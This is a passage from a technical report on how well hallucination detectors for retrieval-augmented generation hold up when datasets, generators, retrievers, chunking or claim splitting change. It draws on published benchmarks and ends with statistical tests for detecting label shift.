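A team with no labels from the new data might do better than a threshold of 0.5 by fitting one on other labelled datasets. Opitz tested this with 11 metrics on five summary datasets, three dialogue datasets and one paraphrase dataset. For each dataset, he fitted Platt scaling on the other eight and then classified that dataset's answers at a probability of 0.5. The mean AUROC was 0.739, and the mean accuracy was 64.0%.

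The gap between those two figures overstates the accuracy lost by fitting on another dataset, because an AUROC of 0.739 is not equivalent to an accuracy of 73.9%. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with the same spread, and the classes were equally common, the best possible threshold would give an accuracy of only about 67%. Accuracy with a threshold fitted on the dataset itself is a fairer baseline. The table gives mean accuracy for each source of fitting data. The last column uses a single threshold on the raw score, chosen to separate the classes in the fitting data as well as possible.

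| Data used for fitting | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Single cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the same dataset | 72.3% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
| Other datasets for the same task | 63.8% | 66.9% | 66.6% |
| All eight other datasets | 64.0% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Datasets for other tasks only | 64.0% | 62.8% | 62.6% |
| One other dataset | 62.8% | 61.7% | 60.7% |

Fitting a threshold on other datasets lowers performance by 8 to 10 points. Data for the same task helps less than one might expect. With Platt scaling, a threshold for summaries was no better when fitted on other summary datasets than on dialogue and paraphrase data. With isotonic regression, same-task data improved performance by about four points. That gain is slightly overstated, because the paraphrase dataset has no counterpart for the same task, so Opitz fitted its threshold on part of that dataset.

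The average loss also depends heavily on which detectors are included. With Platt scaling, the four most accurate metrics, all built on entailment or question answering, lost between 2 and 4 points when the threshold came from the eight other datasets. The other seven lost between 7 and 15 points, but five of those are general measures of text similarity, such as BLEU and BERTScore, that were not designed to detect hallucinations. A team with a purpose-built detector can expect a loss nearer the low end of the overall range.

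The best-ranked system also depended on the metric, though the margins were small. By AUROC, an entailment model called ANLI came first with 0.815 and Q2, which generates questions and compares the answers, came third with 0.807. By accuracy, Q2 came first with 75.0% and ANLI second with 74.0%.

Opitz suggests that ANLI suffered because its scores are so extreme. Their variance is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 for scores between 0 and 1, so almost all of them lie near 0 or 1. According to *MiniCheck*, however, such extreme scores make the choice of threshold unimportant. The accuracy figures do not settle the disagreement, because with other datasets' thresholds ANLI lost less than Q2 under Platt scaling (1.7 points versus 4.3) but more under a single cut on the raw score (4.3 versus 2.8).

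Both views may be partly right. If nearly all of a detector's scores are close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes few decisions. But when the detector misjudges a new kind of document, it may give a hallucination a score near 0, and no reasonable threshold will catch it.

#### Accuracies of 18% and 90%

On SummEval, one of the sets of news summaries, six of the 11 metrics had accuracies between 18% and 22%, while tossing a coin would give 50%. Yet these six metrics ranked the summaries better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.77. Their accuracies were low because almost every summary fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

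Two very different metrics, FactCC and BLEURT, had the same accuracy, 18.4%. The most likely explanation is that 18.4% of the summaries are hallucinated and both thresholds flagged every summary. In that case, flagging nothing would have been right 81.6% of the time, and only four metrics did better. If the company's threshold also flagged everything, reviewers would have to check all 10,000 deployed answers to find the 500 hallucinations.

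The opposite happened on MNBM, another set of summaries. Four metrics had an accuracy of 89.8%, which is probably the share of hallucinated summaries. One of them, BLEU, ranked second of 11 by accuracy even though its AUROC was 0.493, slightly worse than chance. A detector that flags every summary has very low accuracy on SummEval and high accuracy on MNBM, though it doesn't distinguish between summaries on either dataset.

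For this reason, Opitz also reports kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. With the best fitting method for each metric, mean kappa was 20.5 with data from other tasks, 24.0 with data from all the other datasets, 29.8 with data from the same task and 30.8 with data from the same dataset. By this measure, same-task data did almost as well as data from the dataset itself.

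The contrast between these kappa figures and the accuracy table suggests that much of the advantage of fitting on the same dataset came from learning its hallucination rate. That would help a team without labels, because it can correct for a changed rate more easily than for changed scores. But choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates all these kappa figures, and even 30.8 is low.

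### F1 in datasets with very different hallucination rates

In *HalluScan*'s transfer test, the datasets' hallucination rates explain nearly all of the results. Four language models answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, giving 200 answers per dataset. The hallucination rate was 2.5% on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science questions), 74% on Natural Questions (real search queries) and 93% on TruthfulQA (questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions). For each of six detection methods, *HalluScan* chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to all three.

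The first three rows of F1 scores below are the benchmark's averages over the six methods. The last two rows are calculated from the hallucination rates (π). One shows the F1 of a system that flags every answer, 2π / (1 + π). The other shows the F1 the company's detector would have if its recall of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10 carried over unchanged.

| | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
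| Hallucination rate | 2.5% | 74% | 93% |
| Threshold from ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Threshold from Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Threshold from TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Flagging everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Company's detector | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Thresholds transferred between Natural Questions and TruthfulQA had F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.85, but flagging everything would have scored higher on both datasets. These results therefore don't support *HalluScan*'s claim that the two are interchangeable as sources of thresholds. The benchmark's own analysis correctly attributes the pattern mainly to the hallucination rates, so the matrix cannot show whether any detector's scores carried over. At a hallucination rate of 93%, flagging everything even gets a higher F1 (0.96) than the company's much more useful detector (0.89). Recall and FPR for each pair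 of datasets would have shown whether the detectors' scores carried over.

The F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA is also odd. A threshold that maximised F1 on those answers must score at least as high as flagging every answer, because a low enough threshold flags them all. The reported F1 is lower than that, which suggests that the search did not try thresholds that low. The ARC-Challenge column is based on only five hallucinated answers.

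The benchmark's AUROCs are better evidence, since they don't depend on the hallucination rate. Its entailment detector had an AUROC of 0.62 on TruthfulQA but only 0.41 on Natural Questions, where it tended to rank supported answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones, a problem no change of threshold would fix. The AUROC of a method that asks the model to rate its own answer fell from 0.71 to 0.56. These results are weak evidence about groundedness detectors for current models, because they come from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than most deployed systems use, and the labels mostly record whether an answer was factually right rather than grounded.

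Pooling datasets can also make calibration look better than it is. In *HalluScan*, the method with the lowest calibration error over all 600 answers (0.083) measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. Its AUROC was only 0.527. Across the three datasets, 56.5% of answers were hallucinated, so a detector that scored every answer 0.565 would have a pooled calibration error of zero. But its scores would be 0.54 too high on ARC-Challenge and 0.365 too low on TruthfulQA. A company whose traffic mixes document types should measure calibration error separately for each type.

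### Results on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026

Detectors have improved a great deal since AggreFact, but their performance still varies widely between datasets. In mid-November 2026, the top six detectors on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard averaged between 77.8% and 79.5%, according to Hobbs and Hinson, who copied the results to compare with their own system. Each detector scored about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, and about 90% on at least one other dataset.

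The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across these six systems on six of the eleven datasets. The last two columns are for one of the commercial decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested themselves, always with a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy, six leading systems | Recall, one model at 0.5 | FPR, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 59.0–60.6% | 0.51 | 0.30 |
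| CNN | 63.9–67.8% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| XSum | 75.5–78.6% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 77.0–80.8% | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| RAGTruth | 87.0–90.5% | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| REVEAL | 88.6–91.6% | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Systems from several companies all score low on ExpertQA, within two points of each other, so the cause is more likely to be the dataset than any one detector. Its labels may be ambiguous, for example, or its evidence hard to judge. A better threshold probably wouldn't raise scores on ExpertQA close to those on RAGTruth, because the decision model's recall on ExpertQA is only 0.51 even though it already wrongly flags 30% of supported claims.

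On CNN, by contrast, the model wrongly flags only 3% of supported claims but misses nearly two thirds of unsupported ones, so a lower threshold might catch many more with only a modest rise in false flags. On XSum, the same threshold catches twice the share of hallucinations but wrongly flags about nine times the share of supported claims. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that the best threshold is lower on CNN once scores are reversed, even though these detectors are four years newer.

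A second commercial model, from another provider, shows a similar contrast, with a recall of 0.33 on CNN and 0.62 on XSum. But CNN has only 57 unsupported claims. The first model caught 21 of them, which gives its recall a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.50.

FactCG-DBT provides another hint that the threshold is partly responsible. This 2025 model has 0.4 billion parameters, while some of the leading systems have 27 billion, but its leaderboard score on CNN, 70.1%, is higher than any of theirs. Tuning its threshold raised the result to 73.8%. Confirming the threshold's effect on the newer systems would require published AUROCs for each dataset or results at other thresholds.

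On RAGTruth, the decision model has a recall of 0.79 and an FPR of 0.07, close to the 0.80 and 0.10 that the company measured in validation. On CNN, the model's recall is 0.37. If the company's detector had that recall in deployment, it would miss about 315 of the 500 hallucinations instead of 100.

### When pooling or moving data damages the ranking

AUROC itself can change when a benchmark combines several kinds of data. Suppose the company tries a second detector on its 1,000 validation answers, and that half of the hallucinated answers and half of the supported ones are based on news items and the rest on manuals. The detector gives these scores:

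| | Supported | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| News items | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Manuals | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Within each type of document, every hallucinated answer scores higher than every supported one, so the AUROC is 1. Over all the answers together, the AUROC is 0.75, because a quarter of the possible pairs match a hallucinated news answer with a supported manual answer, and in those pairs the supported answer scores higher.

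A single threshold of 0.3 would catch every hallucination but flag all 400 supported answers based on manuals, for a false positive rate of 0.50. A threshold of 0.7 would flag no supported answers but miss all 100 hallucinations in the news answers. With a threshold of 0.3 for news and 0.7 for manuals, the detector would make no mistakes.

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) found this effect in detectors that use a model's internal state. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prewritten right and wrong answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how many times a word appears in a list. They computed statistics from the model's activations as it read each answer. The "attention score" measures how strongly each token attends to itself, and the "hidden score" measures how spread out the tokens'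 internal representations are. The AUROCs below are for the largest errors they inserted.

| Statistic | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The attention score does worse on the combined data than on any single type of question. The hidden score's performance falls from 0.92 on multiplication to 0.57 on the combined data, which is slightly above its result on counting. For both scores, the typical value differs more between types of question than between right and wrong answers.

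The choice of layer probably also explains part of the drop. Yeats and colleagues report the best layer for each column, which is near the end of the network for multiplication and often near the middle for the other two. When the data are combined, one layer has to serve for all three.

Their remedy is to compare each answer with altered versions of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, compute the statistic for each of the six altered answers, and rescale:

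normalised score = (score of the answer − mean score of the altered answers) / standard deviation of the altered answers' scores

A multiplication is now compared only with other versions of the same multiplication, so differences between kinds of question largely cancel out. For the smallest errors, AUROC across all questions combined rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

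The 0.96 is higher than the hidden score's best result for such errors on any single kind of question, which was 0.88. The comparison with altered answers must therefore add information beyond removing the differences between domains. It requires the model to read six more answers for each one checked, and it relies on the answer being a number. For a paragraph drawn from several documents, a team would first have to decide which claims to alter and how. The experiment tested factual errors in short, artificial answers, so the method remains unproven for groundedness.

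Separate thresholds or normalisation can help when a detector still ranks answers well within each domain, but a detector trained on one domain may rank them poorly in another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) studied classifiers that predict errors from the activity of a small set of neurons. It covered five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The classifiers had a mean AUROC of 0.783 on new questions from the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the other domains.

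Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains, but their classifiers may simply have picked up patterns peculiar to each domain. This could easily happen, because each classifier had at least 322,000 neuron features available but only about 1,000 questions per domain. Even when they retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both. The labels also record whether an answer was correct, and some tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of financial news, have little to do with hallucination in RAG.

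Whatever the cause, a new threshold cannot make up for a loss this large. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.783 can match the company's recall of 0.80 while wrongly flagging about 40% of supported answers. At an AUROC of 0.563, it would wrongly flag about 73% of them at the same recall. The team would have to retrain or replace the detector.

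## How a new retriever, generator or document type changes precision and recall

Benchmarks differ in many ways at once, but teams often change a live system one part at a time. They may switch to a cheaper generator, add a collection of manuals, or have the retriever return more passages. Any of these changes can alter recall and FPR even when the detector and its threshold stay the same, and a single accuracy figure may not show the change.

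### Equal accuracy, different errors

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested two OpenAI models and three models from the MiniCheck family as evaluators on validation data from LLM-AggreFact. They counted the four parts of RAGTruth separately, which made 14 datasets, and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Their positive class is "supported", but the figures below use "unsupported" as the positive class.

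The two strongest evaluators were GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B, a MiniCheck model. Each had a gap of more than 20 points between its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on hallucinated claims on 7 of the 14 datasets. In all but one of these cases, the evaluator did worse on the hallucinated claims.

On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 60%, but different error rates. GPT-4 Turbo caught 53% of the hallucinated claims and wrongly flagged 32% of the supported ones, while Bespoke-7B caught 67% and wrongly flagged 47%. On 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one model were flagged by both.

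Newer detectors differ in the same way. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on the same 2,675 RAGTruth answers. All three had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%. The last column shows each judge's precision at the company's 5% hallucination rate, assuming its recall and FPR stay the same.

| Judge | Recall | FPR | Precision at π = 5% |
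|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 0.69 | 0.03 | 53% |
| Jev (decision model) | 0.79 | 0.14 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Sol (general model) | 0.94 | 0.29 | 15% |

The two commercial decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested are relatively lenient, with recall of about 0.67 and an FPR of about 0.11. On a sample of the same claims, a general-purpose frontier model had recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20. Some of these differences might disappear if each model had its own threshold. But a company that replaces one detector with another of the same balanced accuracy, and keeps the threshold at 0.5, could see its review queue triple or its missed hallucinations multiply.

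### Copied wording and paraphrase

The wording of an answer affects its score even when the facts are the same. Godbole and Jia measured how much each claim copies from the document by calculating the share of its consecutive word pairs that also appear there, then sorted the claims into five bins by this share.

The evaluators most often missed unsupported claims that copied heavily from the source document, typically a sentence with one date changed. In summaries and long answers to questions, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the bins with the most copying. They also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when the claims shared little wording with the document, so they penalised fair paraphrase.

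Copying may not be the whole cause, because a heavily copied claim that is still wrong probably contains a subtler error. However, Godbole and Jia cite experiments in which Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) manipulated evaluators' scores using only edits that kept a claim's meaning. Wording itself therefore seems to affect the scores.

A generator's style can change both recall and the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a new generator quotes its sources more closely, and recall falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while FPR falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Over 10,000 answers with 500 hallucinations, the detector would now flag 250 hallucinated answers and 475 supported ones. Precision would rise from 30% to 34%, and reviewers would have half as many supported answers to check. But the detector would miss 250 hallucinations instead of 100, and reviewers wouldn't notice the increase because they see only flagged answers.

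A generator that paraphrases more would raise FPR instead, and stricter checking makes this worse. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which breaks claims into parts and checks each one, wrongly rejected 29% of supported claims on WiCE, compared with 12% for one of the decision models it uses. In a sample of its errors, many occurred because the system rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial missing detail, although AI agents rather than people reviewed that sample.

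### Longer documents and chunking

Longer sources are harder to check. Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models had a balanced accuracy of about 80% on documents under 200 words and about 74% on documents of 400 words or more. The two length groups contain different mixes of datasets, so length is probably not the only cause of the drop.

Many detectors cannot process a long document at once. They cut it into chunks, score how well each chunk supports the claim, and keep the highest score. This fails when the evidence is spread across chunks. If one chunk gives the year a factory opened and another gives the year it closed, neither fully supports a claim that mentions both years, so the detector flags a correct claim.

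Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by running Bespoke-7B twice, first on whole documents and then on chunks of about 500 tokens. The table covers only documents longer than 500 words.

| Dataset | Recall, whole | Recall, chunks | FPR, whole | FPR, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
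| MeetingBank (meeting summaries) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| RAGTruth, Yelp (text from business data) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| RAGTruth, MARCO (answers to search questions) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Chunking generally raised both rates, as a lower threshold would. It made almost no difference on MARCO, perhaps because search questions often need only one passage. To check whether splitting the evidence across chunks was responsible, Godbole and Jia selected the claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking caused the evaluator to flag more than 10% of these claims that it had previously passed. Changes in the opposite direction stayed below 5%.

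If chunking changed the company's rates by as much as it did on MeetingBank, recall would rise from 0.80 to 0.86 and FPR from 0.10 to about 0.19. In deployment, the detector would catch about 30 more hallucinations but raise about 820 more false alarms, and precision would fall from 30% to 20%. Indexing longer documents than those in the validation set could cause this change, even if the detector stayed the same.

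A retriever that returns too many passages can also cause the answer to be truncated. The detector in *Grounding Probes* takes the passages, then the question, then the answer, and cuts anything beyond 4,096 tokens from the end, so it loses text from the answer it is supposed to check before it loses any from the question or passages.

### More passages and different retrievers

Irrelevant passages can also lower recall when a detector uses a claim's highest support score across all passages. Adding a passage can raise that score but never lower it, so the detector is more likely to miss an unsupported claim.

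Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 1% chance of seeming to support a hallucinated answer, independently of the others. If the retriever returns 20 more of them, the chance that none seems to support the answer is 0.99^20, or 82%. The company's recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.65, and it would miss about 173 of the 500 hallucinations instead of 100. If the same 1% chance applied to correct answers, FPR would also fall, from 0.10 to about 0.08. A detector that scores all the passages together may not behave this way, and the extra passages could cause it to raise more false alarms.

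ExpertQA offers some evidence on real retrievers. It includes GPT-4 answers produced in four ways. In two, GPT-4 wrote its answer from evidence the system had already retrieved, either from Google or from Sphere, a corpus of web pages. In the other two, GPT-4 answered first and the system then looked for supporting evidence. The table shows the share of claims that people labelled unsupported and the share that each evaluator flagged.

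| Evidence for GPT-4's answer | Labelled unsupported | Flagged by GPT-4 Turbo | Flagged by Bespoke-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, before writing | 11.7% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| Sphere, before writing | 20.3% | 9.8% | 18.7% |
| Google, after writing | 22.1% | 52.8% | 74.8% |
| Sphere, after writing | 33.5% | 53.8% | 72.8% |

For answers written after retrieval, switching the retriever from Google to Sphere nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims, but GPT-4 Turbo's flag rate rose by only about one percentage point, so a team monitoring that rate would have seen little sign of the change. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 9.8% of claims in the Sphere answers, while 20.3% were unsupported, so its recall was at most 48%.

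Retrieving evidence after the answer was written had a much larger effect on false alarms. With Google evidence, Bespoke-7B's FPR was at most 19% when retrieval came first and at least 68% when it came afterwards. In the second case, GPT-4 had not written its answers from the documents, so their wording probably matched the evidence less closely. The labels may also explain part of the difference. Godbole and Jia warn that human raters sometimes had more information than the evaluators, so a rater could accept a claim that the supplied text does not support.

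On LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, the flag rate followed the hallucination rate more closely. GPT-3 made unsupported claims 18.1% of the time with one set of documents and 28.8% with another, and Bespoke-7B flagged 17.2% and 25.1%. But similar rates do not prove that recall and FPR stayed the same, because misses and false alarms can cancel out.

These comparisons show that a retriever can change the hallucination rate, the error rates, or both, but they do not give a correction that applies to other systems. Mulakkayala and colleagues, whose detector had nearly the same recall and FPR as the company's, note that they have not established whether their results generalise to other retrievers or generators.

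### A new generator

Godbole and Jia also broke down the results by generator. The table shows Bespoke-7B's results on claims from the MARCO part of RAGTruth, where six models answered search questions from retrieved passages. The final column gives the range of FPRs consistent with the other two columns. The FPR is at the lower end if the evaluator flagged every unsupported claim, and at the upper end if it flagged none.

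| Generator | Labelled unsupported | Flagged | Possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 8.0% | 6–8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.6% | 26.2% | 23–27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.0% | 24.5% | 19–26% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0% | 27.6% | 22–30% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4% | 23.9% | 17–26% |

If these labels are right, moving from GPT-4 to Llama 2 70B raised the evaluator's FPR at least fivefold on the same task and at the same threshold. This is a class-conditional score shift. If a company had set its threshold on GPT-4's answers, at least 86% of the claims it flagged from Llama would have been supported.

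However, the labels probably exaggerate the shift. In this version of RAGTruth, at most 6% of GPT-4's answers in any part of the benchmark contain an unsupported claim, and no generator exceeds 38%. *Grounding Probes* reports 9.3% for GPT-4 under the original annotations, and more than 50% for weaker generators. The studies' different splits seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Some of Bespoke-7B's apparent false alarms may therefore be hallucinations that the LLM-AggreFact labels omit, and the weaker models' answers would contain more of these.

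Upgrading a generator can raise the hallucination rate as well as lower it. On Vectara's leaderboard in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Rates also differed widely among the newest models.

But these are the rates at which Vectara's own detector, HHEM, flags outputs at a fixed threshold. Two models with equal hallucination rates would have different flag rates if the detector raised more false alarms on one model's style. With the company's recall of 0.80 and a true hallucination rate of 5%, an FPR of 0.10 gives a flag rate of 13.5%, and an FPR of 0.20 gives 23%. Citing limitations of existing detectors, Vectara's researchers developed an alternative, FaithJudge, a language-model judge that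 uses human-annotated examples of hallucinations (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, 2025).

A detector can still rank answers well after the generator changes. The detector in *Grounding Probes* applies a simple classifier to the internal state of a separate model that reads the finished answer, so it does not need access to the generator. Holding out a generator from training lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was much less stable, at 0.76 over all six generators but 0.40 on the two with hallucination rates near 10%.

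The lower hallucination rate accounts for much of that fall. At the overall rate of 35%, an F1 of 0.76 would imply an FPR of about 0.16 if recall were 0.80. With the same recall and FPR, a rate of 10% would give an F1 of about 0.50. The remaining difference suggests that recall or FPR also worsened on these two generators, though the exact split depends on the assumed recall.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found that, for small language models that run on users' devices, the ranking of detectors changed between model families, so the best detector for one family was not necessarily the best for another. It recommends revalidating detectors on the model that a team will deploy. Its labels concern correctness rather than groundedness, but the advice applies to both.

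### A new kind of conversation

Detectors trained on direct answers to questions can misclassify ordinary conversation. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested three detectors on replies from a legal chatbot. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 hallucinations in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.97 | 31% | 220 |
| HHEM-2.1 | 0.98 | 28% | 254 |
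| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 54% | 79 |

The chatbot often offered suggestions, questions or common-sense remarks, such as that a doctor should have prescribed the right medicine. LettuceDetect and HHEM flagged these because no document supported them. HalluDetect filters out harmless content of this kind, which reduced false alarms by about two-thirds but slightly lowered recall. All three detectors processed the same replies, so the difference cannot be due to the hallucination rate.

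Precision is low in this case because the detector counts questions and advice as claims, while the annotators do not. Raising the threshold might remove some false alarms, but the detector would still count these sentences as claims. A company that adds a chat interface to a document search tool would do better to filter them out before choosing a threshold.

### From claims to whole answers

The number of claims in an answer also matters when a system flags the whole answer because of one flagged claim. If a detector wrongly flags supported claims at rate f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a fully supported answer with n claims is

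answer FPR = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Claim FPR | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

To keep its FPR at 0.10 on ten-claim answers, the company would need a claim checker that wrongly flags only about 1% of supported claims. The two commercial decision models wrongly flag about 11%, so they would wrongly flag 69% of such answers. Longer answers can raise the answer FPR even if the checker remains equally accurate on each claim. If the checker's claim FPR is 2% and a new generator writes ten claims per answer instead of five, the answer FPR nearly doubles.

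Recall also rises, partly because the checker flags some hallucinated answers only for their supported claims. Suppose an answer has one unsupported claim and nine supported ones, and the checker has a claim recall of 0.80 and a claim FPR of 0.10. The checker passes the whole answer only if it misses the unsupported claim and correctly passes the other nine. The probability of this is 0.20 × 0.9^9, or about 8%. Answer recall is therefore 92%, but 12 of those 92 percentage points come from answers in which the checker flags only supported claims. At the company's 5% hallucination rate, the checker would flag about 6,650 of the 10,000 answers, and precision would be 7%.

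Errors within a real answer are seldom independent. If false alarms cluster in the same answers, they affect fewer answers than the formula predicts. The effect is still large in the summaries of media interviews that Godbole and Jia examined. For one generating system, people labelled 19% of claims unsupported, and 49% of summaries contained at least one. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6% of claims and 19% of summaries, which was 13 and 30 points too low. MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 31% of claims and 79% of summaries, which was 12 and 30 points too high. The two evaluators had almost identical balanced accuracies on this dataset, at 68.5% and 68.8%.

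The method of splitting an answer into claims can change these results too. Belikova and Rykov argue that this method is part of the detector because it determines which statements the detector checks and how many. A team that starts splitting long sentences into smaller facts should therefore measure recall and FPR again, even if it keeps the same checker and threshold.

Checking a long answer as a whole avoids compounding but can miss a small error. On the CNN summaries, one of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, while their full system caught 33 and raised the FPR only from 3% to 5%. The full system was right on 15 summaries that the decision model got wrong. In eight of these, it found a single wrong detail by checking one sentence at a time.

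Checking claims separately can miss answers in which every step is supported but the steps together do not justify the conclusion. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) tested detectors on such answers to multi-step reasoning questions, with thresholds set to wrongly flag about 5% of reliable answers. Detectors that looked for evidence for each step caught only 6% to 10% of the faulty answers, while two that examined how the steps fit together each caught 43%. If the company's users begin asking questions whose answers combine several documents, the checker's recall could fall sharply even if it still judges each claim correctly.

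## Finding out which kind of shift has occurred

The effect of a new generator or document collection shows up in the logs before anyone labels an answer. Suppose the company's flag rate, which was 13.5% after launch, rises to 21.1% over the next 10,000 answers. That rise is too large to be due to chance. The generator may be hallucinating more often, or the detector may be raising more false alarms, and the two problems need different fixes.

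### What the logs show without labels

The simplest check uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts of flagged and unflagged answers in two periods. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove that under label shift, the flag rate changes if and only if the hallucination rate does, provided that recall and FPR differ. For the company, a one-point rise in the hallucination rate raises the flag rate by 0.7 points. Without assuming label shift, a steady flag rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because extra misses and extra false alarms can cancel out.

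The score histogram holds more information. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test finds the score at which the cumulative shares of two samples differ most. Under label shift, the gap at any score is the change in π multiplied by the difference between recall and FPR at that score. When π falls from 20% to 5%, the gap at the company's threshold is 0.15 × 0.70, or 10.5 percentage points. With 1,000 validation answers and 10,000 deployed ones, the test detects only gaps of about 4.5 points or more, so it will often miss a change in π of less than about 6 points.

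Other tests compare embeddings of the questions, passages and answers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarity between pairs in one sample to the average for pairs in the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between pairs drawn from different samples. The result is close to zero if both samples come from the same distribution. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the test pools the two samples, then repeatedly splits the pool in two at random and recalculates MMD.

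A domain classifier is a model trained to tell validation inputs from deployment inputs. The team trains it on half of the data and tests it on the other half. If the test half contains 500 inputs from each source and the classifier gets 540 of the 1,000 right, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier also ranks inputs by how typical they are of deployment, so people can read the top ones. But it may succeed for trivial reasons, such as dates that appear only in newer documents.

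*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on small images, simulating shifts by adding noise, rotating some images or removing part of a class. The table shows the share of these shifts each test detected.

| Test | 100 new images | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the classifier's scores | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared on its decisions | 22% | 40% | 46% | 57% |
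| Domain classifier | 21% | 42% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on compressed image features | 43% | 53% | 61% | Not run |

Scores were more informative than decisions at every sample size. Changes in class frequency were among the hardest to detect. When part of one class was missing, the KS test detected the change 33% of the time with 500 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

Score tests can still miss changes that barely affect the scores. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that score tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of male to female patients in chest X-rays. With 250 mammogram exams, score tests detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features from trained image models detected at least 80%. However, the feature tests detected fewer than half of the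 changes in disease prevalence, so running both kinds of test is safer. In the company's case, an embedding test might detect the move from manuals to news items even if a chart of the scores did not show it.

A detected shift may also be harmless. When Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of objects by viewing angle, the tests detected a clear difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They suggest labelling the examples that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment and checking the model's accuracy on them. This quickly shows whether new kinds of input cause errors. Because these examples are not a random sample, their error rates do not apply to the traffic as a whole.

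### Why unlabelled scores cannot settle the matter

Under label shift, the histogram of deployment scores must be a mixture of the two validation histograms, one for hallucinated answers and one for supported answers. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) test this in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* by finding the mixture closest to the deployment scores and using simulation to check whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce.

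This test can rule out label shift. If recall and FPR have not changed, a flag rate of 21.1% implies a hallucination rate of 15.9%, since 0.80 × 0.159 + 0.10 × 0.841 = 0.211. In that case, 7.2% of answers should score above the company's high threshold. If only 3% did, no hallucination rate would fit both the 21.1% and the 3%.

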